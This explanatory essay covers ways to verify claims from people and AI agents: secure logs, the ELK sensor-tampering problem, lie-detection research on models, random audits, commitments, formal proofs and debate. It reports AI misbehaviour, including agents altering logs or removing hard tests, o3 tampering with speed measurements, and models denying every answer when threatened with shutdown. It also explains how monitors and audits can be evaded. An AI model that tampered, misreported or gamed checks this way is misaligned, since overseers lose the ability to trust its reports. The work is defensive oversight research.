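|---|---|---|
| The agent's summary | The agent | What the agent reports, which may leave things out |
| A log file in the agent's working folder | The agent | Little more than the summary, if the agent has a reason to deceive |
| A log on the same computer, under a separate account | An agent that gains control of the computer | Which commands ran, if the account stayed secure |
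| A log copied at once to a separate computer | Whoever runs that computer | Which commands ran up to the moment when the agent could have interfered |
| An outside company's record of a payment or message | That company | That the payment or message reached it |

Even if the original log is secure, an overseer who asks the agent to paste the relevant lines into its report is relying on the agent to copy them faithfully. The agent may alter the lines, or paste genuine ones and leave out those that matter.

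Even a secure log records only what happened, not whether the work was good. It may show that 200 tests passed but not that the agent had removed the difficult ones, unless it also records changes to the tests. A missing entry is evidence that something did not happen only if the system would have recorded it. Overseers give long logs to other AI models to read, as AISI did in its study of cheating. Even if the log is independent of the agent, the model reading it may not be, for instance if both models come from the same developer and tend to make the same mistakes.

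### When the AI can change what the sensors show

A log is no help if an AI system can change what the log measures. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this difficulty in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and controls the vault's doors and machinery, while people watch through a camera. Developers train the AI to act so that the camera shows the diamond in place. The AI could do this by stopping thieves, or by putting a picture of the diamond in front of the lens.

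The camera's recording would be genuine in either case. But the AI needs an internal model of the vault to plan its actions, and that model may represent the diamond as gone. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting an AI to report such information when people can't check it with their own sensors.

The obvious approach is to train the AI to answer questions, using examples where people are sure of the answer. Let z stand for the AI's internal model of a situation and s(z) for what the sensors show. Developers want the AI to learn

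answer = truth(z)

but it may learn instead

answer = what a person would believe after seeing s(z)

These rules give the same answer and earn the same reward in every example where people judge correctly, so developers can't tell from the training data which one the AI has learned. The rules give different answers only when the sensors are misleading, and then the second one makes the AI repeat the error. Extra cameras make deception harder, but the problem remains if the AI can make all of them show something false.

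In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research turned part of this problem into a test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They built four text datasets, one of them a version of the diamond vault, in which each example had several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. When all the measurements were positive, a detector had to tell whether the outcome was real or tampering had made them positive. It could learn from easier examples without tampering.

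Disagreement between sensors was one useful clue. If tampering affects two sensors but misses a third, the contradictory readings give an example of what tampering looks like inside the model, and a detector can search for similar activity where all the sensors agree. The clue disappears if an AI tampers only when it can reach every sensor. The researchers' methods beat simple alternatives on most of the collections but fell short of the best possible score. The researchers had written tampering into the examples, so the test did not show whether an AI would choose to do it.

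In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to make programs run faster, had sometimes interfered with the measurement of their speed. This showed that measurement tampering happens in practice, although METR could still find it by reading what the model had done.

Work on detection has had mixed results. In late 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They fitted simple detectors to the models' internal activity. The best one recovered 89% of the accuracy lost to the false answers, and 75% on questions harder than those it had learned from. But these models had learned to answer correctly when the name was absent, so their internal activity very likely still encoded the right answer. The RLHF-trained model on which Wen and colleagues' detector failed may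 not have encoded it.

An overseer who can open the vault doesn't need to solve this problem, because she can send a person to look at the diamond, as EY tried to learn whether the money existed by asking Wirecard to move it. She has to choose a check that the AI can't influence, so the AI should not control the door or escort the visitor. Such a check is easy to arrange for a diamond or a bank balance, but much harder for a large computer program in which the AI may have hidden a flaw, because a person can look at the flaw and not recognise it.

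## Unexpected questions, prior commitments and random checks

When no bank or clerk has a record of what happened, the verifier has little besides the claimant's account. She can still gain an advantage by choosing her questions after he has settled on a story. A liar can prepare for the questions he expects, but rarely for every question she could ask. The Reddit poster, for instance, was able to send a badge but couldn't name a coworker.

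### Two people who say they had lunch together

Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, tested this on pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some of the pairs were lying. An interviewer questioned each person alone, first with questions that liars would expect and then with ones that were harder to foresee, such as where the nearest diners had sat in relation to the front door. Each person also had to draw the layout of the restaurant.

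The liars' answers matched each other less well than the truth tellers' did, but only on the unexpected questions. Comparing the drawings correctly classified 80% of truth tellers and 75% of liars. Matching drawings therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.25, or 3.2, which would raise a verifier's belief that the answers were truthful from 50% to about 76%.

The explanation in *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions* is that truth tellers can answer an unexpected question from memory, while liars have to invent an answer on the spot. Two liars questioned separately will seldom invent the same answer.

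Later results are less impressive. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017), in *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, combined studies of three techniques: asking unexpected questions, making the interview more mentally demanding, and encouraging people to say more. These methods classified 71% of statements correctly, compared with 56% for standard interviews. But *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* describes an objection by Levine and colleagues that the 71% average mixed statistical analysis of transcripts, which was right 78% of the time, with human judgments, which were right only 62% of the time. If liars and truth-tellers are misclassified at the same rate, those figures give likelihood ratios of about 3.5 and 1.6.

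In new experiments from the same paper, interviewers who asked unexpected questions still judged no better than chance. Observers who read the transcripts afterwards did somewhat better. A reporter who tries the method should therefore write down the answers and compare them later rather than trust her impression during the conversation.

### Details that somebody could check

Nahari, Vrij and Fisher proposed a related method, the verifiability approach, in 2014. They argued that liars want to give details, because a detailed story sounds honest, but also want to avoid details that an investigator can check, because these might expose the lie. Liars should therefore be more likely to give details that nobody can check, such as a stranger with a dog, than checkable ones, such as a card payment or a named companion. The interviewer counts the checkable details.

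The meta-analysis *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* found that truth tellers give more verifiable details than liars, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49 across 28 comparisons). Palena, Caso and colleagues, in *The Verifiability Approach*, found a similar difference of 0.42 among 1,532 people. If the counts follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.49 lets the best cut-off classify about 60% of each group correctly. Truth tellers are then only 1.5 times as likely as liars to score above the cut-off (the likelihood ratio).

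The difference was smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible, as most real liars do. In a direct replication, the liars had stolen an exam and the truth tellers had gone about ordinary business on campus. The replication found a difference of 0.49, compared with 1.14 in the original experiment. Counting all the details, checkable or not, separated the groups better, with a difference of 0.80.

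A liar who uses a language model can add as many details that look checkable as he likes. The invented ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* had a docket number and judges' names, and would have scored well on a count of such details. They helped the court only because somebody looked them up.

### Limits that an AI does not share

Interview methods rely on the mental effort that lying takes for people. *Detecting lies in investigative interviews through the analysis of response latencies*, for example, uses slow replies and errors on unexpected questions to detect people claiming a false identity. A man who has memorised a false date of birth may hesitate when asked for the matching star sign. A language model would give the right sign at once, and so would a person using a chatbot during the interview.

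| What makes lying hard for a person | How an AI model differs | What a verifier can try instead |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering earlier answers | It can reread the conversation | Ask a copy that has not seen those answers |
| Inventing details quickly | It needs seconds | Compare the details with facts it had no access to |
| Matching an accomplice's inventions | Copies of one model tend to invent similar things | Ask about something with many equally plausible answers |
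| Staying calm | It may have no equivalent of stress | Look for other signs inside the model, with uncertain results |

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that interrogation works on people partly because liars are more likely to be stressed. Researchers don't yet know whether models have any internal state that consistently accompanies deception.

An unexpected question can still expose a model that has prepared for the obvious one. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to believe that the user was a woman, or that the user was a man, and to deny having any belief about the user's gender. One model said it had no information about this when asked directly, but used the feminine form of the verb when asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French. Across a set of these indirect tasks, the better of two base models acted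 on its hidden belief 78% of the time, either in its answer or in its private reasoning. The researchers could write these tasks because they knew what the model was hiding, but an overseer usually doesn't know this.

Another method in the same study needs no such knowledge. After a model makes a statement, the overseer asks it 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a classifier looks for patterns in how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on each. The classifier had an AUC of 93% on models that were only instructed to lie, compared with 50% for guessing. On models that had learned to lie in training, the AUC fell to 62%, and the classifier did no better than chance at the threshold the researchers had set. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) also found that detectors trained on examples of models lying did poorly on unfamiliar kinds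 of lie, where they barely beat models prompted to look for lies without that training.

### Questioning separate copies

An overseer can also copy a conversation with a model and continue each copy differently. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lying to Win*, using a version of Twenty Questions. The model chose an object from a short list, such as apple, banana, orange and pear, and answered a few questions that fitted all of them. The researchers then copied the conversation and asked one copy whether the object was an apple, another whether it was a banana, and so on through the list. If every copy says no, at least one is contradicting the model's earlier choice.

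None of the three models denied every object when nothing was at stake. When the models were threatened with shutdown for losing, Qwen-3-235B denied every object in 42% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 27%, but GPT-4o never did. The method works because no copy can see what the others are asked. It would miss a model that settled on the same false object in every copy. The results also come from models that are now old.

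Copies may also agree without any plan. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that have no right answer and compared their answers with people's. Even when told only to pick an option, the models agreed with each other more often than the people did. Models from the same family agreed most. So if two copies each invent a lunch at a restaurant, both might put the table by the window, and that match would be much weaker evidence that the lunch happened than the same match between two people.

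The simplest form of separate questioning is to ask a model the same thing repeatedly in new conversations. This can catch wrong answers that vary, but it tends to miss those that stay the same. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to science and trivia questions with 15 further attempts at each. A method that measures disagreement between attempts detected wrong answers that varied with AUCs of 82% to 92%. On wrong answers that stayed the same every time, its AUCs were 36% to 54%, about the same as guessing or worse.

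Larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones. Suppose that in 1,000 questions a small model makes 300 varying errors and 100 repeated ones, and a large model makes 50 varying errors and 100 repeated ones. Asking the questions again can expose up to three quarters of the small model's errors but only a third of the large model's. The large model is more accurate, but its remaining errors are harder to find by asking again.

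Asking a different model may help more. On questions where one model in the study repeated the same error every time, a larger model from another company consistently made that error in only 9.6% of cases. Hossain and colleagues found much more overlap between newer leading models, so this figure may be too low today.

Comparing models' reasons can reveal disagreement that comparing their answers would miss. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) tested six models on clinical questions. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time on average, but only about 9% of the medical concepts that either model cited in support appeared in both explanations. Models that repeated an answer more consistently tended to score lower on a measure of whether their stated reasons were faithful.

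Repeating a question is more useful when a model has the right answer but gives it only sometimes. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese models whose training makes them censor topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The researchers asked two of the models 90 questions, each ten times. The models often made false claims but sometimes answered correctly, which showed that they had the information.

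The researchers then showed each model its own answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate. The models judged them nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Asking a model directly about its last answer was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed to errors more often after truthful answers than after false ones. An overseer may therefore learn more if the model is not told that the answers are its own. The researchers had selected questions that often produced false answers, preferring those that sometimes produced true ones too, so the method may work less well on a model that never answers such questions truthfully.

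### Live checks on a face or a voice

A video call used to be a hard test for an impostor because he had to respond immediately. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, cite a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. An impostor now needs one public photograph of the person he is impersonating, a consumer graphics card, and software that feeds the fake video into the call as if it came from a webcam.

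Services that verify identity remotely often ask people to turn their heads, smile or cover an eye, in random order. A recorded fake cannot follow such instructions, but a live face swap can, because a real person makes the gesture and the software replaces only the face. Completing the gesture is therefore weak evidence that the face is real, though the movement may cause visible errors in a fake one.

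Firc and colleagues tested this in 108 sessions with six volunteers, who appeared as themselves in 36 sessions and used one of two face-swap tools in the rest. A detector had an AUC of 88% while the volunteers sat still, and 99% when averaged over a series of random gestures. The complete system rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions and accepted 2 of the 72 fakes, so a genuine session was about 32 times as likely to pass as a fake one. That ratio could be very different elsewhere, because the test used only six volunteers and two tools.

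One kind of gesture, covering part of the face, made fakes harder to detect. When volunteers did this while using a tool called FaceFusion, the detector's AUC fell to 84%, from 91% when they sat still. The researchers had switched on a FaceFusion feature that keeps hands visible in front of the fake face, which may explain the drop. Someone who chose this gesture because it had exposed older tools would now make the impostor harder to detect.

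The fakes were also slower. People using their own faces typically took 3.1 seconds to pass the check, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two tools. Faster hardware will probably shrink this gap, and an honest person on a slow connection may look like a fake.

A telephone call allows fewer tests than a video call, because the listener can't see the caller turn their head. There is also less evidence on live synthetic voices. *The agentic caller always rings at scale* (McConvey, 2026) covers a warning from Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, that AI callers can imitate real customers in large numbers. *Deepfake Crypto Scams* (Stone, 2026) reports that the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. The complaints cover fake celebrity videos as well as live calls, so they don't show how often criminals fake a voice in conversation.

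Stone recommends checking through a separate channel, as auditors do. An employee who gets a call that seems to be from the boss could call back using the number in the company directory. The employee could also ask about something only the real boss would remember, which tests the caller's knowledge instead of appearance.

Another approach relies on the caller having registered earlier. In October 2026 Zoom added an identity check from World, Sam Altman's identity company, to show that a caller is not a deepfake, as Hale (2026) reports in *Zoom can now tell you for sure that the person you're speaking*. A check like this can confirm that the caller is a real person, as Wirecard's trustee in Singapore was, but not that he is honest.

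### Fixing the record before the question

Choosing the question late is useful only if the claimant can't secretly change his story afterwards. To commit to a record, he publishes its hash in advance but keeps the record private. When he reveals the record, anyone can check that it has the same hash. If the record is short, such as "yes" or "no", a reader could find it by hashing every likely answer. To prevent this, he adds a long random number to the record before hashing, and later reveals both.

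The verifier may also need to know when he made the commitment. Haber and Stornetta addressed this in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They began with the laboratory notebook, in which researchers write dated entries in sequence and leave no blank pages, so that nobody can insert an entry later. In their digital version, a timestamp service signs the document's hash together with the time. C2PA cameras now use this kind of service.

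A dishonest service could still sign a false date. To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta linked the certificates by including in each one a hash of information from the one before. Anyone who inserted a backdated certificate would break the link to the next. Their company, Surety, later printed a summary hash in The New York Times every week. To rewrite Surety's chain, a forger would have had to replace old newspapers in libraries all over the world, which is much harder than swapping a catalogue in one library, as John Drewe could.

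Append-only public logs apply the same idea to large numbers of records. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers developed in the early 2010s, logs the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, until one value is left. With 1,024 entries this takes ten rounds, and a verifier needs only ten hashes to confirm that an entry is in the log. Another short proof shows that yesterday's log is the unchanged beginning of today's. A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people, so users have to compare the final values they receive.

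A timestamp can be strong evidence that a document wasn't fabricated recently. The document in the food delivery hoax was dated October 2024, and a trusted timestamp from that month would have ruled out its having been generated in January 2026. But few honest employees timestamp papers in case they later become whistleblowers, so a missing timestamp is only weak evidence of fabrication.

A commitment shows that a record existed by a certain time, not that the record is true. A researcher can invent data before committing to them, and an AI agent can falsify its log before sending the hash. The claimant may also have made other commitments without revealing them. Someone who wants to appear able to predict ten coin tosses can commit separately to all 1,024 possible outcomes, then reveal only the correct one. A public log that lists every commitment under the claimant's name would expose the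 trick, because a verifier could ask about the other 1,023.

### Sixty checks on a thousand records

A verifier can test whether committed records are true by comparing a random sample with reality. Suppose a charity commits to 1,000 records of wells it has dug, but 50 of the wells do not exist. A donor then picks 60 records at random and sends an inspector to each site. The chance that all 60 wells exist is

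950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941 ≈ 0.042

The inspector therefore has a 95.8% chance of finding at least one missing well. If the charity can write its records after it sees which 60 numbers the donor has drawn, it will assign those numbers to real wells, and the chance falls almost to zero. An AI generator can produce all 1,000 records, with photographs, in an afternoon, but it cannot build the missing wells before the inspector arrives.

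In the earlier deterrence example, where forging costs 2 and success is worth 10,000, a penalty of about 435 is enough to deter forgery if the detection probability is 95.8%. If the charity can wait until the sample is drawn before forging, no penalty is enough, because the inspector detects nothing.

Random checks are much better at finding widespread fraud than a single lie.

| False records among 1,000 | Chance that 60 checks find one | Chance that 300 checks find one |
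|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 5 | 27% | 83% |
| 10 | 46% | 97% |
| 50 | 96% | Nearly 100% |

If all 60 checks succeed, the donor has good evidence that fewer than about 5% of the wells are missing, but very little evidence that every well exists. The inspections also have to be accurate. If the inspector recognises a missing well only half the time, perhaps because local staff show him a neighbouring one, the chance of finding at least one of the 50 missing wells drops to about 78%.

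The charity must not be able to predict the sample when it commits. One solution is to derive the sample from a public lottery drawn afterwards, which neither side controls. Calculating the sample from the commitment itself is riskier, because the charity could change one of its random numbers, recalculate, and repeat until the sample missed every false record. With a 4.2% chance of success each time, this would take about 24 attempts on average, which a computer could finish in less than a second.

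An overseer can use the same procedure on an AI agent that has processed 1,000 insurance claims. The agent first commits to all its decisions. She then picks 60 claims at random and has people decide them again from the original files. This should expose an agent that was careless throughout. An agent that cheated on one very large claim would escape 94% of the time, so she should check all the largest claims and sample only from the rest.

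## Claims that anyone can recompute or repeat

Some claims can be checked without trusting an inspector, because anyone who doubts them can redo the work. A donor who samples a charity's wells still has to trust the inspector.

In 1644 the French scholar Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number with 21 digits, as prime. In 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that it was not, but his method did not reveal any factors. Frank Nelson Cole found them in 1903. According to a well-known story, he presented them to the American Mathematical Society without saying a word, by working out this multiplication on the blackboard:

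193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927

Cole reportedly spent three years of Sundays finding the factors, but anyone can check them by hand in a few minutes. The check is conclusive whether the factors come from a professor, a known liar or a chatbot. A forger with an AI generator can produce a convincing bank letter, but not two wrong factors with the right product. The multiplication doesn't show who found the factors, though, so Cole would have needed other evidence to prove that he found them first.

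### A random number generator from the 1990s

In October 2026, a similar check settled a long argument about American cryptography. In 2000 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, equations that many websites use for digital signatures. The best-known ones have the form

y² = x³ − 3x + b (mod p)

where p is a large prime and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. The number b depends on the hash of another number, called the seed. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). Because of the hash, the NSA could not simply choose b. But it could have tried one seed after another until it got a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. The suspicion was reasonable because the NSA had put a backdoor in a random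 number generator, as Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out.

For years the main evidence about the seeds was the recollection of Jerry Solinas of the NSA. He said they were hashes of a joke, perhaps "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but could not remember the exact words. He died in early 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for anyone who could find out where the seeds came from.

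Anthropic's model Claude found that the seeds were the output of drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock, and did not come from a joke. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the program to check this. If it starts from the clock reading for 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, its 1,842nd candidate is the published seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves.

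The match is not a coincidence. A seed has 160 bits, so there are about 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. Trying the first 10,000 candidates for every second of 1997 and 1998 would take about 6 × 10¹¹ guesses. The chance that any of them would match an unrelated seed is less than 1 in 10³⁶. This calculation doesn't depend on how Claude got the idea or whether Anthropic described its work accurately.

The result limits what the NSA could have done, though it does not show what the agency intended. Two cryptographers had described a way to plant a weakness, but it required about 10²¹ seeds to choose from, or 70 bits. Valsorda calculates that the NSA had barely 30 bits, or about a billion choices, even if it could pick any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. That is too few for this technique to work. Some details are still unexplained, such as why the standard left out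 about half of the valid seeds.

A check is also persuasive when the checker would have preferred a different result. In July 2026 Anthropic announced an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a future standard. HAWK's designers had more reason than anyone to find a mistake in the attack, but they confirmed it and withdrew the scheme, according to The Hacker News (2026).

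### A proof that a program can check

Most mathematical claims need a longer argument than one multiplication, and such arguments are slow to read. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Anthropic recounts that mathematicians had been checking it for two months when one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap. Wiles took about a year to repair the gap.

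Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. Its kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps or from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and it applies the same rules to every author's proofs. Writing the proof is the hard part, because it must include even the steps that a mathematician would skip as obvious.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. It has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. According to its documentation, nobody has refereed it as mathematics.

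Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that, during the run, a shared platform checked each theorem separately, assuming the other theorems it relied on. When the last theorem passed, a Claude agent told its colleagues that the honest description was still "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then compiled the whole proof as one project, which would have failed if a step had been missing or if the proof had used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. A second kernel, written independently by other programmers, also accepted the proof.

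Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalise the theorem, reports on his blog in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that he compiled the code and ran a checking tool on it. Anthropic had given him access to a machine with 500 GB of memory. A strict verifier would use her own computer, which is possible because the code is public. But a full build takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores, so in practice only people who can rent a large computer can repeat the check.

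Some of the agents' intermediate statements were false as first written. One agent reviewed and approved a false lemma, and another agent later found a counterexample. Such mistakes waste time, but they can't get into the finished proof unless Lean has a fault, because a false statement has no valid proof.

### What people still have to read

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement means what its readers think. A dishonest claimant can exploit this.

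Suppose a company sells a sorting program with a formal proof that its output is always in order. The proof could be valid even if the program always returned an empty list. The buyer also needs a proof that the output contains the same items as the input. A valid proof can also be uninformative because its assumptions can never hold. Any claim about "every whole number that is both even and odd" can be proved, because there are no such numbers.

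The definitions behind a statement matter too. *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?* (Asher, 2026) shows that stating the theorem in Lean takes only a few lines. But in a Zulip Chat Archive discussion (2023), Jireh Loreaux imagined somebody announcing a proof and asking readers to ignore a default setting hidden somewhere in 500 files. Such a setting could change what the power sign means without changing how the theorem looks.

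Comparator, the tool that Buzzard ran, guards against this trick. It compares the theorem with a reference file that uses only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main public library. A sceptic then has to read a short statement and a few widely used definitions instead of 13 million lines.

She should also look at the list of axioms. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a fake proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a screenshot, with Lean's blue check marks. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) explains that one of Lean's text functions returned an empty text when evaluated normally, but the full original text when run as compiled code. This led to a "proof" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement follows from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The trick relied on trusting the compiled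 code, which Lean records as an extra axiom, so a command that lists the axioms exposes it. The developers fixed the function within five days.

The names of theorems can also mislead. Anthropic's proof contains results named after mathematicians such as Ribet and Mazur, but only in the restricted versions that the proof needs. This doesn't weaken the final theorem, but someone who cited the code as a proof of Ribet's general theorem would be making a false claim, even though the proof in the code is valid.

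### Proof by question and answer

A verifier can sometimes check a claim by asking questions, even if she could not check it alone. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed this idea in their 1980s paper *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a verifier who can do only modest calculations but can toss coins that the prover can't see.

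The protocol needs two properties. Completeness means that if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover can convince her with more than a small probability. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, so it comes from a mathematical argument rather than from guesses about how liars behave.

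One of the original examples is about squares. Take the numbers from 1 to 14 that share no factor with 15: 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 11, 13 and 14. If you square any of them and divide by 15, the remainder is always 1 or 4, so only 1 and 4 count as squares here. Suppose the prover claims that 2 is not a square.

1. The verifier secretly picks a number r from the list and tosses a coin.
2. If the coin shows heads, she sends the remainder of r² after division by 15. If it shows tails, she sends the remainder of 2r².
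3. The prover has to say which way the coin landed.

If she picks r = 7, she sends 4 for heads or 8 for tails. Whatever she picks, heads gives 1 or 4 and tails gives 2 or 8, so a prover who can recognise squares always answers correctly.

If the prover falsely claims that 4 is not a square, tails means sending the remainder of 4r². Heads and tails then each give 1 or 4 equally often, so the prover cannot infer the result of the coin toss from the number he receives and has to guess. A false claim survives 20 rounds with a probability of about 1 in a million.

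When the number is 15, the verifier could list the squares herself. When it has hundreds of digits and she doesn't know its factors, nobody has found a practical way for her to recognise the squares, but each round still takes her only a few multiplications. The test fails if the prover learns the coin toss in advance, just as a surprise interview question fails if the interviewee expects it.

Adi Shamir later proved that interactive proofs exist for a very large class of problems, including determining who wins many kinds of board game with perfect play. However, the prover may need an impossible amount of computing.

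### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) applied interactive proofs to AI in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove it to a fixed verification program. Training makes the model succeed more often, but the program's soundness does not depend on training, so the program rejects false answers just as reliably when the model is badly trained or deceptive.

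They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is the pair −1 and 3:

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6

Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. Since 6 divides both numbers, it is their greatest common divisor. No pair of integers works for the false answer 3, because the left-hand side is always a multiple of 6.

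A small model trained on examples of accepted proofs gave the right answer 98.8% of the time but proved it only 60.3% of the time. When the training examples also showed the intermediate steps of the calculation, it proved 96.0% of its answers. Without those steps, about 97% of the unproved answers were correct, so a missing proof was only weak evidence of an error.

The method requires a sound verification program. Writing one to check divisors is easy, but nobody knows how to write one for questions such as whether a business plan is wise.

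### Two AI systems arguing before a judge

When no program can check an answer, a second AI system might help a person check it. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two systems argue for opposite answers while a person judges which is right. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the total of 1,024 receipts. The first states a total for each half of the pile, and the second points to the half whose total is wrong. They split that half again, and after ten rounds only one receipt is left. The judge only has to read that receipt to see who was right.

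This works only if the honest debater can find the error. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater might prevent this with an obfuscated argument, which has many plausible steps and a flaw that neither side can locate.

For example, suppose that before 1903 a dishonest debater claimed that Mersenne's number, 2⁶⁷ − 1, was prime. If a number is not prime, it has a factor no larger than its square root, here about 12 billion. The debater divides the candidates up to that limit into 1,000 equal ranges and asserts that each range contains no factor. Only the sixteenth assertion is false. An honest opponent would have known from Lucas's work that an error existed, but not where. He could have won by presenting Lucas's proof instead, but many questions have no such alternative.

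Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, breaks the claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability for each smaller claim and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover must then identify which estimates are too high or too low, and the debate continues on those.

In the example, the estimator gives each of the 1,000 statements a 99.9% chance of being true, which allows for one false statement. In a simplified scoring rule, the prover gains 0.001 for each true statement she calls underrated and loses 0.999 for the false one. If she calls all of them underrated, her gains equal her loss. She can't do better because she doesn't know where the factor is.

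But an honest prover whose number really is prime might face the same estimates and also be unable to refute them. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. It is still unknown how many important questions have stable arguments.

Experiments with simpler debates have given mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. If they had no bias towards either answer, their verdict had a likelihood ratio of about 7 with a debate and 1.5 without.

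Debate helps less when the debaters have no private text to quote. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat hearing from a single adviser, but on tasks where everybody had the same information, it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often a weaker system could successfully oversee one that was 400 points stronger on the Elo scale used in chess. The estimates were 51.7% in a debate game and 10.0% when the weaker system had to spot a hidden flaw in code.

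All these experiments used models much less capable than those of late 2026. They also measured the judges' success on questions with known answers, but an overseer judging a real dispute does not have the answer.

### Running an experiment again

Correct factors multiply to the same number every time, but the results of an experiment can vary when it is repeated. A verifier who repeats an experiment learns how probable the claim is, and how much she learns depends on what she repeats.

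The easiest check is to rerun the claimant's code on the claimant's data. This would have exposed o3's claims about programs it had never run, but it does not expose invented data. If Aidan Toner-Rodgers had shared invented data for his study of materials scientists, a reader could have rerun the analysis and found the same 44% rise in discoveries.

Rerunning an experiment can reproduce a lucky result. AI experiments often begin from random numbers, so results differ from run to run. Suppose a worthless change to a training method looks like an improvement in 5% of runs. An agent that tries 20 random starting points has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success, and it can report that run and omit the others. Anyone who repeats the run from the same starting point will get the same success. Someone who tried 20 new starting points would see about one success, and could tell that the reported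 one was luck.

Hidden tests are a similar check on code. The overseer runs the program on cases its author has not seen, so a program that only recognises the published examples fails. Hidden tests lose their value if the author can keep resubmitting and see the score each time, because the author can then revise the program until it passes.

Independent replication, in which someone else repeats the experiment and collects new data, is slower but gives stronger evidence. Suppose a replication confirms a real effect 80% of the time and a nonexistent one 2.5% of the time. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 32. If the effect had a 20% chance of being real beforehand, a success raises that to 89% and a failure lowers it to about 5%. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies. Nearly all the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but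 only 36% of the replications did.

| Check | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code on the same data | Output that the code never produced | Invented data |
| Rerun from new random starting points | A lucky run | Invented data, or a flaw in the method |
| Hidden tests | Code that works only on the published examples | Anything the tests don't measure |
| Replication with new data | Invented data and chance results | A flaw that both experiments share |

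Kosmos is an AI system that reads papers and analyses data for hours before writing a research report. Its developers had independent scientists check 102 statements from its reports (Mitchener et al., *Kosmos*, 2025). The scientists reproduced 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis and confirmed 82.1% of those based on the literature. They judged only 57.9% of the statements that interpreted or combined findings to be accurate.

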